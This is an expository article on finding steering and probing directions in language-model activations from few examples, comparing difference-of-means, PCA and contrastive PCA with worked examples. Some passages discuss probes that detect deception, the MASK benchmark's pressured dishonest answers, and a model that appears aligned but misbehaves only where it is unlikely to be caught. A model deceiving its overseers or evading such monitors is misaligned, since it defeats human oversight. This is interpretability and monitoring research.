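# Finding behavioural directions in neural network activations from few examples

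## Behavioural directions and how they are used

A behavioural direction is a line through the space of a neural network's internal states. Examples that show some behaviour, such as flattery, refusal or deception, differ along that line from examples that do not. Researchers detect the behaviour by measuring how far an internal state lies along the line, and change the behaviour by shifting the state along it. Both uses take only simple arithmetic once the direction is known. Finding the direction is harder, especially from only a handful of examples of the behaviour, and researchers have different views on how to do it.

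### Activations and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Its layers then update these vectors in turn, and the network uses the final vector to compute probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position; h denotes an activation and d its length. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta used in much steering research, has 32 layers and a d of 4,096, according to the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025). A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations of 4,096 numbers each.

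The layers work by addition. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, each layer contains an attention module, which mainly moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each module reads the current activation and adds its output to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the activation after a given layer is a running sum:

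activation after layer ℓ = initial token vector + all attention outputs up to layer ℓ + all MLP outputs up to layer ℓ

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can easily intervene by adding a vector to it. Later layers then process this vector together with the other terms.

It also explains why people look for directions instead of just inspecting single numbers. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which gives some reason to study the units individually. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Rotating its coordinates would preserve the computation, so a concept may lie along any direction. Even in MLPs, single units often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated.

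### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) links its prominence to a 2013 finding that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if adding one fixed vector turned a male word into its female counterpart. The pattern was less consistent than it first seemed. A well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on one test of such analogies but below 30% on a larger one.

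For language models, Barez and colleagues define the hypothesis as the claim that concepts have directions that can be used to both measure and steer. Projecting an activation onto a concept's direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong form of the hypothesis, every concept has such a direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of them. In the weak form, some concepts have such a direction, but not necessarily all.

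The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis has counterexamples. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a recurrent network (an older design that reads its input in sequence) stored token positions in concentric shells. These counterexamples may be weaker than they seem, since *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that circles can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional. The same paper notes that researchers still disagree about whether "linear" should mean only that each feature has its own one-dimensional direction, or also that features add and scale as vectors do. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims.

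The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute, because any concept without a direction falls outside the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing the claim for one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset at a time. An experiment with a small network trained on records of the board game Othello shows how much the result can depend on the choice of feature. Linear classifiers that used the network's activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

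Finding a direction for one behaviour requires only that the weak form hold for that behaviour, and the direction need not be unique. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that distinguish deceptive from honest responses. They repeatedly found a predictive direction, projected it out of the activations and searched again. This produced about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in each of two larger models.

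### Reading and steering

Let v be a behavioural direction, scaled to length one. A detector multiplies each entry of the activation vector h by the matching entry of v and adds up the products. The sum, written vᵀh, is the projection of h on v, and the detector raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Researchers call a small classifier of this kind a probe. Steering with v means replacing h with h + αv while the model runs. The multiplier α is the steering strength, and a negative α steers the model away from the behaviour.

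*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses the same vector to measure a character trait and to try to change it. The models played economic games such as the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much money to share. The trait's score was the projection of the layer 20 activation onto the vector, averaged over the tokens of the response. Adding a multiple of the vector at the same layer tested whether the trait, and with it the model's choice in the game, would shift.

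The two uses rest on different claims. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, in which the input leaves a linearly readable mark on the activation, from its use, in which the rest of the network depends on that mark to produce the output. A successful probe is evidence only that the representation has formed, so an intervention is needed to support the claim that the network uses it.

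A contrast set consists of n examples, of which n₊ show the behaviour (the positive class) and n₋ do not (the negative class). To define the remaining terms, we use a two-dimensional contrast set with four examples in each class.

| Class | Activation h | Projection on v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| positive | (6, 6) | 8.4 |
| positive | (2, 4) | 4.4 |
| positive | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| positive | (4, 4) | 5.6 |
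| negative | (3, 2) | 3.4 |
| negative | (−1, 0) | −0.6 |
| negative | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| negative | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

The class means are μ₊ = (4, 5) and μ₋ = (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A threshold of 3.9 on the projections separates the classes perfectly.

The within-class covariance Σ describes how examples scatter around the mean of their own class. To compute it, one subtracts the class mean from each activation, then averages the squares and products of the resulting coordinates. In the example, the variance is 2 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the covariance between them is 1, so Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). (Many statisticians divide by n − 2 instead of n, which rescales the matrix without changing the ratios between its entries.) The variance along any unit vector u is uᵀΣu, which is 2.32 along v.

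The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine between v and the second axis, u = (0, 1), is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The class means are 4 apart along u and 5 apart along v, but the variance is 1 along u and 2.32 along v. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is 4.0 along u and 3.3 along v. Which direction is better depends on whether the spread should count, and much of the disagreement over methods starts with that question.

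Steering the negative example (1, 0) by adding 5v gives (4, 4), which is one of the positive examples, and raises the projection by exactly 5. Some authors, including Braun, add the mean difference at its full length, so a multiplier of 1 produces the same shift. Comparing steering strengths across papers therefore requires knowing the length of the vector each one multiplies.

### Where contrast sets come from

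The most tightly controlled contrast sets consist of multiple-choice questions. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) took questions with two options, one of which matched the behaviour, and made two prompts from each question by appending a different option's letter to each. Braun's example for short-sightedness offers the model a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. The positive prompt ends with the letter for the 10 dollars, and the negative prompt ends with the letter for the 100. The researcher records the activation at the letter in each prompt. Since the prompts are otherwise identical, subtracting one activation from the other cancels the topic, length and wording of the question.

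Subtracting one activation from the other within a pair does not remove the effect of the answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separated by letter, A from B, but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. The positive answer should therefore be A in about half of the pairs and B in the rest.

Opposed prompts produce more natural text. In *Persona Matters* (2026), one system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) tells the model to display a trait, and another tells it to display the opposite. The model writes answers to 20 questions, using five wordings of each prompt, and the researchers average the activations over the tokens of each answer. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies a similar method to 53 traits. The method needs few resources and works for anything a model will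 do on request. Its weakness is that the direction reflects whatever the instructions evoked. For probes that detect deception, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in performance to the choice of prompt.

Labelled transcripts are the closest to the data a monitor would process in practice. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used emails labelled as spam or not, and honest and dishonest responses from a 70-billion-parameter model. The responses came from MASK, a benchmark in which the model first answers a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and then answers under pressure, for example after being told that the user's boss says 1905 and that it must agree. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly without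 pressure, so that the positive class would contain dishonest answers rather than answers given out of ignorance.

That filter deals with one confound, a property other than the behaviour that differs between the classes. Transcripts from ordinary use can contain many more, because nobody has matched them for topic, length or style.

### Why examples are few

A developer can generate hundreds of multiple-choice pairs in an afternoon, but examples of the behaviours that matter most for safety are scarcer. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe a future in which a laboratory has many records of acceptable conduct and perhaps one to three verified cases of misconduct. They say this could happen either because training has removed most unsafe behaviour, or because the model only appears to be aligned and misbehaves rarely or in circumstances where it is unlikely to be caught.

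The second possibility worries them more, and it undermines the easy ways of getting data. Nobody knows in advance which inputs trigger the behaviour, so nobody can write questions to elicit it. Researchers can still instruct the model to deceive, but it is an open question whether deception on request affects the activations in the same way as deception without instruction.

Because d is in the thousands, a good fit on the contrast set is very weak evidence that a direction is related to the behaviour. Ten points in 4,096 dimensions can be split perfectly by a direction under any labelling, even a random one, unless the points happen to line up in some special way. Infinitely many directions will split them, and most have nothing to do with the behaviour. The covariance is even harder to estimate than the means. For d = 4,096, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from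 fewer than d examples has no inverse, which some methods need.

The problem is somewhat easier if activations vary mostly along far fewer than d directions. The number of these directions, called the effective dimension, may matter more than d.

### Three views of how to find a direction

The simplest method is to take the difference of means, the direction from μ₋ to μ₊, and ignore the scatter around each mean. In the example, this gives v.

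Another approach is to compare the variances of two datasets. Its main method, contrastive PCA, looks for directions along which a target set varies a lot and a background set varies little. The results depend on which sets are chosen. With the four positive examples as the target and the four negative ones as the background, it would find nothing useful, because both classes vary in the same way. It is better suited to data in which the behaviour adds variation of its own, or in which large variation unrelated to the behaviour hides the variation of interest.

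The remaining view treats the search as a problem of separating classes. Linear discriminant analysis maximises the gap between the class means relative to the spread within the classes, so in the example it gives higher scores to directions close to u. It can use the covariance to give noisy directions less weight, but this requires estimating the covariance first.

The choice of method might matter little with plenty of clean data. It matters more when examples are few, because a method that models the scatter of the data may gain from doing so or may fit chance patterns in the sample. It also matters more when one class vastly outnumbers the other, or when the classes differ in topic as well as behaviour. A direction that separates the classes better may not be better for steering, because a detector can use any signal that accompanies the behaviour, while steering works only if the later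 layers respond to the change.

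## The case for the difference of means

Computing a difference of means takes two averages and one subtraction. It requires no training and no covariance matrix, which makes it an obvious default. Its supporters make the stronger claim that it would be the right direction even if more elaborate methods were just as easy to compute. They have proved it optimal in several senses, each under its own assumptions, and in an early experiment, it changed a model's answers more than a trained classifier's direction did.

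### Computing the vector

Contrastive activation addition computes the difference from pairs of examples:

1. Take N pairs of prompts, such as the multiple-choice pairs described earlier.
2. Run the model on both prompts in each pair and record the activation at the answer, at one chosen layer.
3. Within each pair, subtract the negative activation from the positive one.
4. Average the N differences to get the steering vector.
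5. While the model writes, add α times this vector at the same layer, at every token position after the user's prompt.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ)

Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found that layer 13 or its neighbours worked best in Llama 2 7B Chat. They also rescaled the vectors for different behaviours to a common length. An older method, activation addition, subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another, and they argue that averaging over hundreds of such pairs removes much of the noise. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

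In the 13-billion-parameter model, the answer that accepted correction by humans had an average probability of 0.57 on 50 held-out questions. Adding the vector with a multiplier of 1 raised this to 0.83, and a multiplier of −1 lowered it to 0.45. Steering worked less well for sycophancy, where both multipliers lowered the score, from 0.63 to 0.60 and 0.56. Although the vectors came from multiple-choice questions, they also affected free text. In the 7B model, GPT-4's average rating for accepting correction rose from 2.82 to 4.70 out of 10, while its rating for refusal stayed at 4.62.

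Without pairs, one averages each group separately:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h₊ − (1/n₋) Σ h₋ = μ₊ − μ₋

The groups can differ in size. If one group contains the first member of each of the same N pairs and the other contains the second, the two formulas give the same vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

For the eight activations in the earlier table, pairing each positive example with the negative example in the same position gives a difference of (3, 4) every time. Another pairing gives differences of (5, 6), (−1, 2), (5, 6) and (3, 2), which also average to (3, 4). So the vector does not depend on which positive example is paired with which negative one. Pairing still matters because it determines which examples end up in the two groups.

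### The best constant shift

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whatever the input. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, therefore ask which constant vector brings negative activations closest to their positive partners. They measure closeness by the average squared distance that remains after the shift:

L(v) = E‖h₊ − (h₋ + v)‖²

The gradient of L is 2v − 2E[h₊ − h₋], which is zero only at v = E[h₊ − h₋], the mean of the differences. L is convex (bowl-shaped), so this point is its minimum. The proof assumes only that the two classes have finite means. It extends to vectors the fact that the mean of a list of numbers has the smallest average squared distance to the entries.

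The theorem holds for any data because it only identifies the best constant shift, and even the best one may work poorly. In the pairing where every difference is (3, 4), the shift carries each negative example exactly onto its partner, and L is 0. In the other pairing, the same vector is still optimal, but L is 10.

The distance used in L also counts a unit of movement equally in every direction, but later layers may respond strongly to some directions and ignore others. The theorem doesn't refer to the model's output, so the link to behaviour has to come from experiments. Im and Li do find that the mean difference steers best on most of the behaviours they test.

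Another gap is that L only measures what happens to negative examples. In use, steering also shifts activations on inputs where the model would have shown the behaviour anyway. Im and Li found that adding the mean difference lowered the target answer's average probability on test questions where the unsteered model already preferred that answer. This happened on all seven datasets, with drops of between 7 and 53 percentage points. The overall scores still improved because the gains on the other questions were larger. I think the paper's most practical warning is that the best vector for shifting negative examples can do harm on inputs that don't need steering.

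Im and Li's appendix also relates the mean difference to logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. Logistic regression adjusts its weights in small steps to predict the labels better. If the weights start at zero and the classes are equally large, the first step points exactly along μ₊ − μ₋. Later steps can move the weights away from this direction, and Im and Li expect this especially when there are few samples. Supporters of the two methods disagree, in effect, about whether these later steps remove noise from the direction or add it.

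### A guarantee when the model's concept is unknown

A 2023 post by Nora Belrose for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, starts from the concern that a researcher's labels may not match the model's own concept. For example, a researcher might label statements as true or false, while the model represents something slightly different, such as what people commonly believe. The researcher wants to shift the model's concept but can observe only the labels.

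The argument assumes that the model's concept is a linear function of the activation, η(h) = βᵀh + c, with β unknown. It also assumes that η predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess. The first result is that βᵀδ must then be positive, where δ = μ₊ − μ₋ is the difference of means.

To see why, suppose that βᵀδ were zero or negative. The average of η over the positive examples would then be no higher than its average over the negative ones. Replacing every score by its class average cannot increase the expected loss if the loss is convex, as it is in logistic regression. Replacing both class averages by the overall average then cannot lower the scores of the positive examples or raise those of the negative ones, so the loss again cannot increase. The resulting constant guess is at least as good as η, which contradicts the assumption.

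Conversely, any β with βᵀδ > 0 beats a constant guess if we rescale it and choose c suitably. The labels therefore determine only which side of the plane perpendicular to δ contains β.

Adding a unit vector u to the activation changes η by βᵀu. If u points along the mean difference δ, this change is positive for every β that satisfies the assumption. For any other direction, some permitted β makes the change negative by an arbitrarily large amount, so the mean difference is the only safe choice in the worst case.

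In the running example δ = (3, 4), and the second axis, (0, 1), separates the classes by more standard deviations than δ does. Suppose the model's β is (2, −1). With c = 0, its scores average 3 for the positive class and 1 for the negative class, so it carries some information about the labels. A unit step along the second axis changes η by −1, which is the wrong way, while a unit step along δ changes it by 0.4. If β is instead (−1, 5), the second axis gives a change of 5 and δ gives only 3.4. Using δ guarantees that η moves the right way whenever the positive class scores higher on average, but for some β another direction would move it further.

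The value of this guarantee depends on how plausible the unfavourable cases are. The assumption admits predictors that barely beat a constant guess, and a researcher who believes that the model tracks the behaviour well has reason to rule most of them out. The theorem also guarantees only the sign of the change, since some permitted predictors hardly respond to δ. It applies to the true class means, whereas an estimate from a few examples points somewhat away from δ, so for some permitted β a step along the estimate would move η the wrong way. Finally, later layers are not linear, so a small step may move η as intended while a large one has a different effect.

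The same reasoning applies to removing a concept. If an edit makes the two class means equal, δ is zero, so βᵀδ cannot be positive and no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. A follow-up post from EleutherAI gives an optimality result for erasure similar to the one for steering.

### The shortest way across the boundary

*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais et al., 2026) compares directions by how far an activation must move to cross from one class's region into the other's. A shorter move is preferable because large shifts tend to damage the text. The method computes the difference of means from the model's own fine-tuning data, but the geometric proof applies to any data that meet its two assumptions.

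One assumption is that the activations of both classes together have an elliptical distribution. Points of equal probability density then form nested ellipsoids that are centred on the overall mean and share a set of perpendicular axes. The other is that a flat boundary perpendicular to one of these axes, u, separates the classes perfectly.

The proof uses reflection. Flipping the sign of an activation's coordinate along any axis other than u leaves the density unchanged, because the ellipsoids are symmetric, and leaves the class unchanged, because the class depends only on the position along u. Every activation therefore has an equally likely mirror image in its own class, so within each class the coordinates along the other axes average to zero. Both class means then lie on the line through the overall mean in the direction of u, so the difference between them points along u.

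The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, along u. A path at an angle θ to u is longer by a factor of 1/cos θ. The two directions in the running example are 37 degrees apart, which makes the path 25% longer.

Perfect separation is unrealistic but not essential to the proof. The same reflection would work if the probability of belonging to the positive class depended only on the position along u and rose with it. The assumption that u is one of the axes is harder to relax. Bodin and colleagues call it mild because u can be any axis, including one with little variance. But there are only d axes, and training a model doesn't obviously force the boundary for a behaviour to be perpendicular to one of them.

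If the boundary is tilted relative to the distribution's axes, the mean difference leans towards directions in which activations vary a lot. For an elliptical distribution with covariance S and a boundary perpendicular to w, the mean difference is parallel to Sw. Suppose the variances along two axes are 9 and 1, and w lies halfway between them. The mean difference then points along (9, 1) instead of (1, 1), and the path to the boundary is 28% longer than necessary. Multiplying the mean difference by S⁻¹ recovers the direction of w, which is also the direction given by linear discriminant analysis, the main rival to the difference of means. So under the elliptical model, the difference of means gives the right direction only when the boundary lines up with an axis, and linear discriminant analysis is the better choice otherwise.

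The proof is also about distance to a boundary between labelled examples. Whether the model's behaviour changes at that boundary is a separate matter.

### Steering judgements of truth

Early on, the experiment in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) did the most to connect these arguments to model behaviour. It used simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" to study Llama 2 models. Marks and Tegmark computed their version of the mean difference, which they called mass-mean probing, from unpaired groups of true and false statements.

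"The Geometry of Truth" argues that logistic regression can miss the direction of truth even without a confound. Suppose truth and an unrelated feature have different directions that are not perpendicular, and the unrelated feature varies equally among true and false statements. Its average is then the same in both classes, so it cancels out of the mean difference, leaving the direction of truth. Logistic regression instead tilts its direction to reduce interference from the unrelated feature, which can improve classification but moves the direction away from the one that represents truth.

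Their method therefore uses δ for steering, but Σ⁻¹δ for classifying new examples from the same distribution. Σ⁻¹δ corrects for the scatter within the classes and coincides with linear discriminant analysis. On data from other distributions, the method classifies with δ, because the correction may no longer fit.

To find out where to intervene, they ran the model on a prompt ending in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced its activations one at a time with those from a prompt that named Toronto instead. Some of the replacements that moved the answer towards "TRUE" were at the end of the statement and at the punctuation after it. They then shifted this group of activations along each probe's direction. Each test prompt contained two labelled statements about the meanings of Spanish words and a third for the model to label. Most of the directions came from statements on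 other subjects, so the test required some generalisation.

The table gives the size of the effect. In each cell, the first number is for turning false into true and the second is for turning true into false. A score of 0 means that the shift did nothing. A score of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones or, for the second number, that it labelled true statements "FALSE" as confidently as false ones.

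| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Locations of cities, with negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
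| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The mean difference performed much better than logistic regression in the 13B model, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model its advantage was much smaller, and for city locations logistic regression was better at making the model treat true statements as false.

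The size of the shifts may explain part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the mean activation for false statements gave the same score on its own probe as the mean activation for true statements. The shift is then the full vector δ for the mean difference, and the projection of δ onto the chosen direction, which is always shorter, for any other. A logistic regression direction at 60 degrees to δ, for example, would receive a shift half as long. The experiment therefore does not show how the directions would compare at equal length, or with the steering strength tuned separately for each.

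The paper leaves the result in the last row unexplained. The directions in that row came from text that was neither true nor false and differed only in whether its final token was probable. The probes were poor at classifying truth in general, yet the mean difference scored 0.70 at turning false into true in the 13B model. One likely reason is that truth and probability were strongly correlated (0.95) on the Spanish statements. A large effect on the output therefore does not establish that a direction represents the concept the researcher had in mind.

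### When there is no negative class

Sometimes a researcher has examples of a behaviour, such as writing fantasy stories, but no clear opposite to compare them with. Mean-centring replaces the mean activation of the negative examples with that of a general dataset, usually a sample of text similar to the model's training data.

Using the positive mean alone works badly because activations do not scatter around zero. They share a large offset. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write an activation from the target data as

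h = a·f + b + noise

where f is the direction of the behaviour, a is its strength in that example, and b is the shared offset. Averaging over many examples removes the noise but keeps b. The mean of general text is approximately b, so subtracting it leaves a multiple of f.

In one experiment, researchers averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, separately for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up which tokens each average most resembled. Without centring, all three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

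They also added a vector to the activations of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to try to make it perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital when given only the country. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English to French. Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the shared offset did not predict which layers it would help.

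If the general dataset is a mixture of the positive and negative classes, with a share p of positive examples, then subtracting its mean from the positive mean gives (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋). This has the same direction as the ordinary mean difference and, for a rare behaviour, almost the same length, because p is close to zero. The general mean is averaged over so many examples that nearly all the estimation error comes from the positive mean. If the positive examples also differ from general text in other ways, the direction will include those differences too.

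### What else the difference contains

The main objection to the method is that a mean difference contains everything that differs between the classes on average. Suppose the behaviour has direction f, some other property has direction g, and their contributions add. Then

μ₊ − μ₋ = (difference in average behaviour) · f + (difference in average property) · g

If dishonest answers are longer than honest ones in the contrast set, length becomes part of the vector, and steering with it may change the length of answers. Collecting more examples of the same kind does not help, because it only estimates the honesty and length parts of the vector more precisely. The optimality proofs do not help either, because the best constant shift from short honest answers to long dishonest ones includes length, and the worst-case guarantee allows any side effect as long as the concept moves in the right direction.

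ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, gives an example from the stories about sport. Their average contains the shared offset, something about sport, and something about being a story. Subtracting the mean of general text leaves both sport and story. Subtracting the mean of stories on mixed subjects leaves only sport, and the tokens closest to the resulting vector included "scoreboard", "spectators" and "Wembley". A subtraction can also add something. "Love" minus "hate" gives more love and less hate, which are two changes unless the model represents them as exact opposites. These were informal trials, as the author acknowledges, but they show that the choice of negative examples is part of the definition of the behaviour.

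Supporters reply that a researcher can choose the negative examples well, because whatever a pair of examples shares drops out of the difference. Panickssery and colleagues argue that changing only the answer letter within each pair isolates the behaviour, "canceling out other confounding variables".

Taking the difference of means cancels any property that both members of a pair share, provided that the property contributes the same vector whether or not the behaviour is present. It does not fully cancel a property that changes along with the behaviour, as the answer letter can. If the positive answer is A in 60% of the pairs instead of half, a fifth of the full difference between A and B remains in the vector. Free text has many such properties, including tone, length and choice of words, and nobody can balance all of them by hand. Researchers can study how much these properties distort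 the vector by planting a known confound in the contrast set.

The reply also holds only if someone can write the pairs. A developer who starts with a few verified cases of misconduct from ordinary use does not yet have matching negative examples. They could run the model again on the same inputs until it behaved acceptably and use those responses as the negative class. These responses would match the misconduct cases in topic and request, but not in length or wording.

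## The case for contrasting variances

The mean difference depends on well-matched negative examples. Methods that contrast variances use the scatter of the activations instead. They can reveal a behaviour that nobody has labelled, and they can use a background dataset to identify which variation to ignore.

### PCA on paired differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Zou and colleagues (2023) applied it to contrast pairs in their work on representation engineering, which reads and controls concepts through a model's activations. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), a software toolkit for steering, uses a version of this method by default.

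Let dᵢ = h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ be the difference within pair i. The steering vector is the unit vector w with the largest average squared projection of these differences:

(1/N) Σᵢ (wᵀdᵢ)² = wᵀMw, where M = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ

At the maximum, Mw = λw, so w is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ. M stretches w by a factor λ without turning it. This eigenvalue equals the average squared projection, so the solution is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

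M equals δδᵀ + C, where δ is the mean difference and C is the covariance of the differences around it. The first term pulls the PCA direction towards δ, and the second pulls it towards the directions in which the differences vary most from pair to pair. In the running example, the result depends on the pairing. When the differences are identical, C is zero and PCA returns the direction of δ. With the other pairing, it returns (0.65, 0.76), about 4 degrees away from δ.

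Small choices in the code can matter more than this. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built another steering toolkit, describe two variants:

- **PCA on pair-centred activations.** This subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members. The resulting vectors are dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, which average to zero, so PCA returns the leading eigenvector of M again.
- **PCA on the differences.** Standard PCA first subtracts the average of its inputs, which here is δ. Only C remains. In the first pairing nothing is left to analyse, and in the second the result is 15 degrees away from δ.

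The formula in *Dialz* omits this subtraction and so keeps the mean shift. The representation engineering baseline in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean of the negative class from each positive activation and takes the leading direction of the results. Two papers that report on "PCA steering" may therefore have tested different vectors.

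None of the versions determines the sign of w. If w maximises the average squared projection, so does −w, and a wrong guess would steer the model away from the behaviour. Xu and colleagues compare the average projections of the positive and negative examples, and multiply w by −1 if the positive average is lower. This works well when the averages clearly differ, but when they are close, a few examples can decide the sign by chance.

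Swapping the members of a pair turns dᵢ into −dᵢ but leaves dᵢdᵢᵀ unchanged, so M does not depend on which member shows the behaviour. A researcher can therefore compute the line from unlabelled pairs and use labels only to choose its direction. The mean difference does not work on unlabelled pairs, because differences with random signs average to roughly zero.

PCA is less useful when the labels are reliable. It can help when the behaviour shifts some pairs much more than others, because squaring gives the large shifts more weight. But squaring also gives more weight to large differences unrelated to the behaviour.

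### When the behaviour is not the first component

Suppose the behaviour separates the members of every pair by 5, and an unrelated property varies along a perpendicular axis, independently in each member, with a variance of 16. The variances of independent quantities add when one is subtracted from the other, so the average squared difference is 32 along the unrelated axis and 25 along the behaviour's. PCA therefore returns the unrelated axis, but in the mean difference the unrelated property averages out as the number of pairs grows.

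Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, provide evidence that this happens in practice. They used nine datasets of paired texts, in which one text asserts a claim and the other denies it. Without using labels, they computed the first five principal components of the paired differences at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. They measured how accurately each component distinguished true from false. The table shows results for six of the datasets, with activations from the answer itself and from the full stop after it.

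| Dataset | Answer: first component | Answer: best of components 2–5 | Full stop: first component | Full stop: best of components 2–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.94 (fourth) |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Locations of cities | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.97 (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.92 (second) |
| Film reviews | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
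| COPA (causes and effects) | 0.54 | 0.71 (second) | 0.49 | 0.65 |

At the answer token, the first component usually tracks truth, probably because the answer is what mainly changes within a pair. At the full stop, the first component is close to chance on three datasets where a later component scores above 0.9, which means PCA captured the information but ranked something else above it.

If there were many labelled pairs, we could test each component and keep the best. With only three, an unrelated component has a one-in-four chance of matching all the labels if its sign can be chosen to fit. If four of the five components are unrelated and behave independently, the chance that at least one of them fits perfectly is about 68%.

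### Subtracting a background

Abid and colleagues introduced contrastive PCA in 2018. Its background set should contain the same irrelevant variation as the target set but little or none of the behaviour. Let T and B be the covariance matrices of the target and the background, each computed around its own set's mean. The score of a unit vector u is its variance in the target minus r times its variance in the background:

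uᵀTu − r·uᵀBu = uᵀ(T − rB)u

As with ordinary PCA, maximising this over unit vectors gives an eigenvector equation, (T − rB)u = λu. Each eigenvector's score is its eigenvalue, so the method keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. When r = 0, it reduces to PCA on the target set.

Suppose one axis represents topic, the other represents the behaviour, and the two are uncorrelated. Topic has a variance of 10 in both the target and the background. The behaviour has a variance of 4 in the target and 1 in the background.

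| Weight r | Topic: 10 − 10r | Behaviour: 4 − r | Chosen axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | topic |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | topic |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | tie |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | behaviour |
| 3 | −20 | 1 | behaviour |

The top-scoring direction switches from topic to behaviour when the weight r passes 2/3. But r can also be too large. Activation space has many directions along which hardly anything varies in either set, and their scores stay near zero whatever the weight. Once r exceeds 4, the behaviour's score is negative and these directions rank first. The useful range here is 2/3 to 4, but a researcher with real data would not know the range in advance and would have to try several weights.

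Using the positive class as the target and the negative class as the background can miss even an obvious behaviour, because centring each set on its own mean removes any shift between the two means. Suppose every target example shows the behaviour equally strongly and every background example lacks it. The sets may lie far apart, but if the variance along the behaviour axis is 1 in both, the behaviour's score is 1 − r. This is below the topic's score when r < 1 and equal to it when r = 1.

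The method works when the behaviour varies inside the target set. If a share p of the target examples shows it, and the two groups are a distance g apart along the behaviour axis, then

variance in the target = variance within each group + p(1 − p)g²

When half the examples show the behaviour, a within-group variance of 1 and a gap of about 3.5 give the variance of 4 in the example. When only 1% show it, the same gap gives 1.12. The useful range for r then shrinks to between about 0.99 and 1.12, even though the topic variance is the same in the two sets. I would therefore not expect contrastive PCA to find rare misconduct in a large collection of ordinary transcripts.

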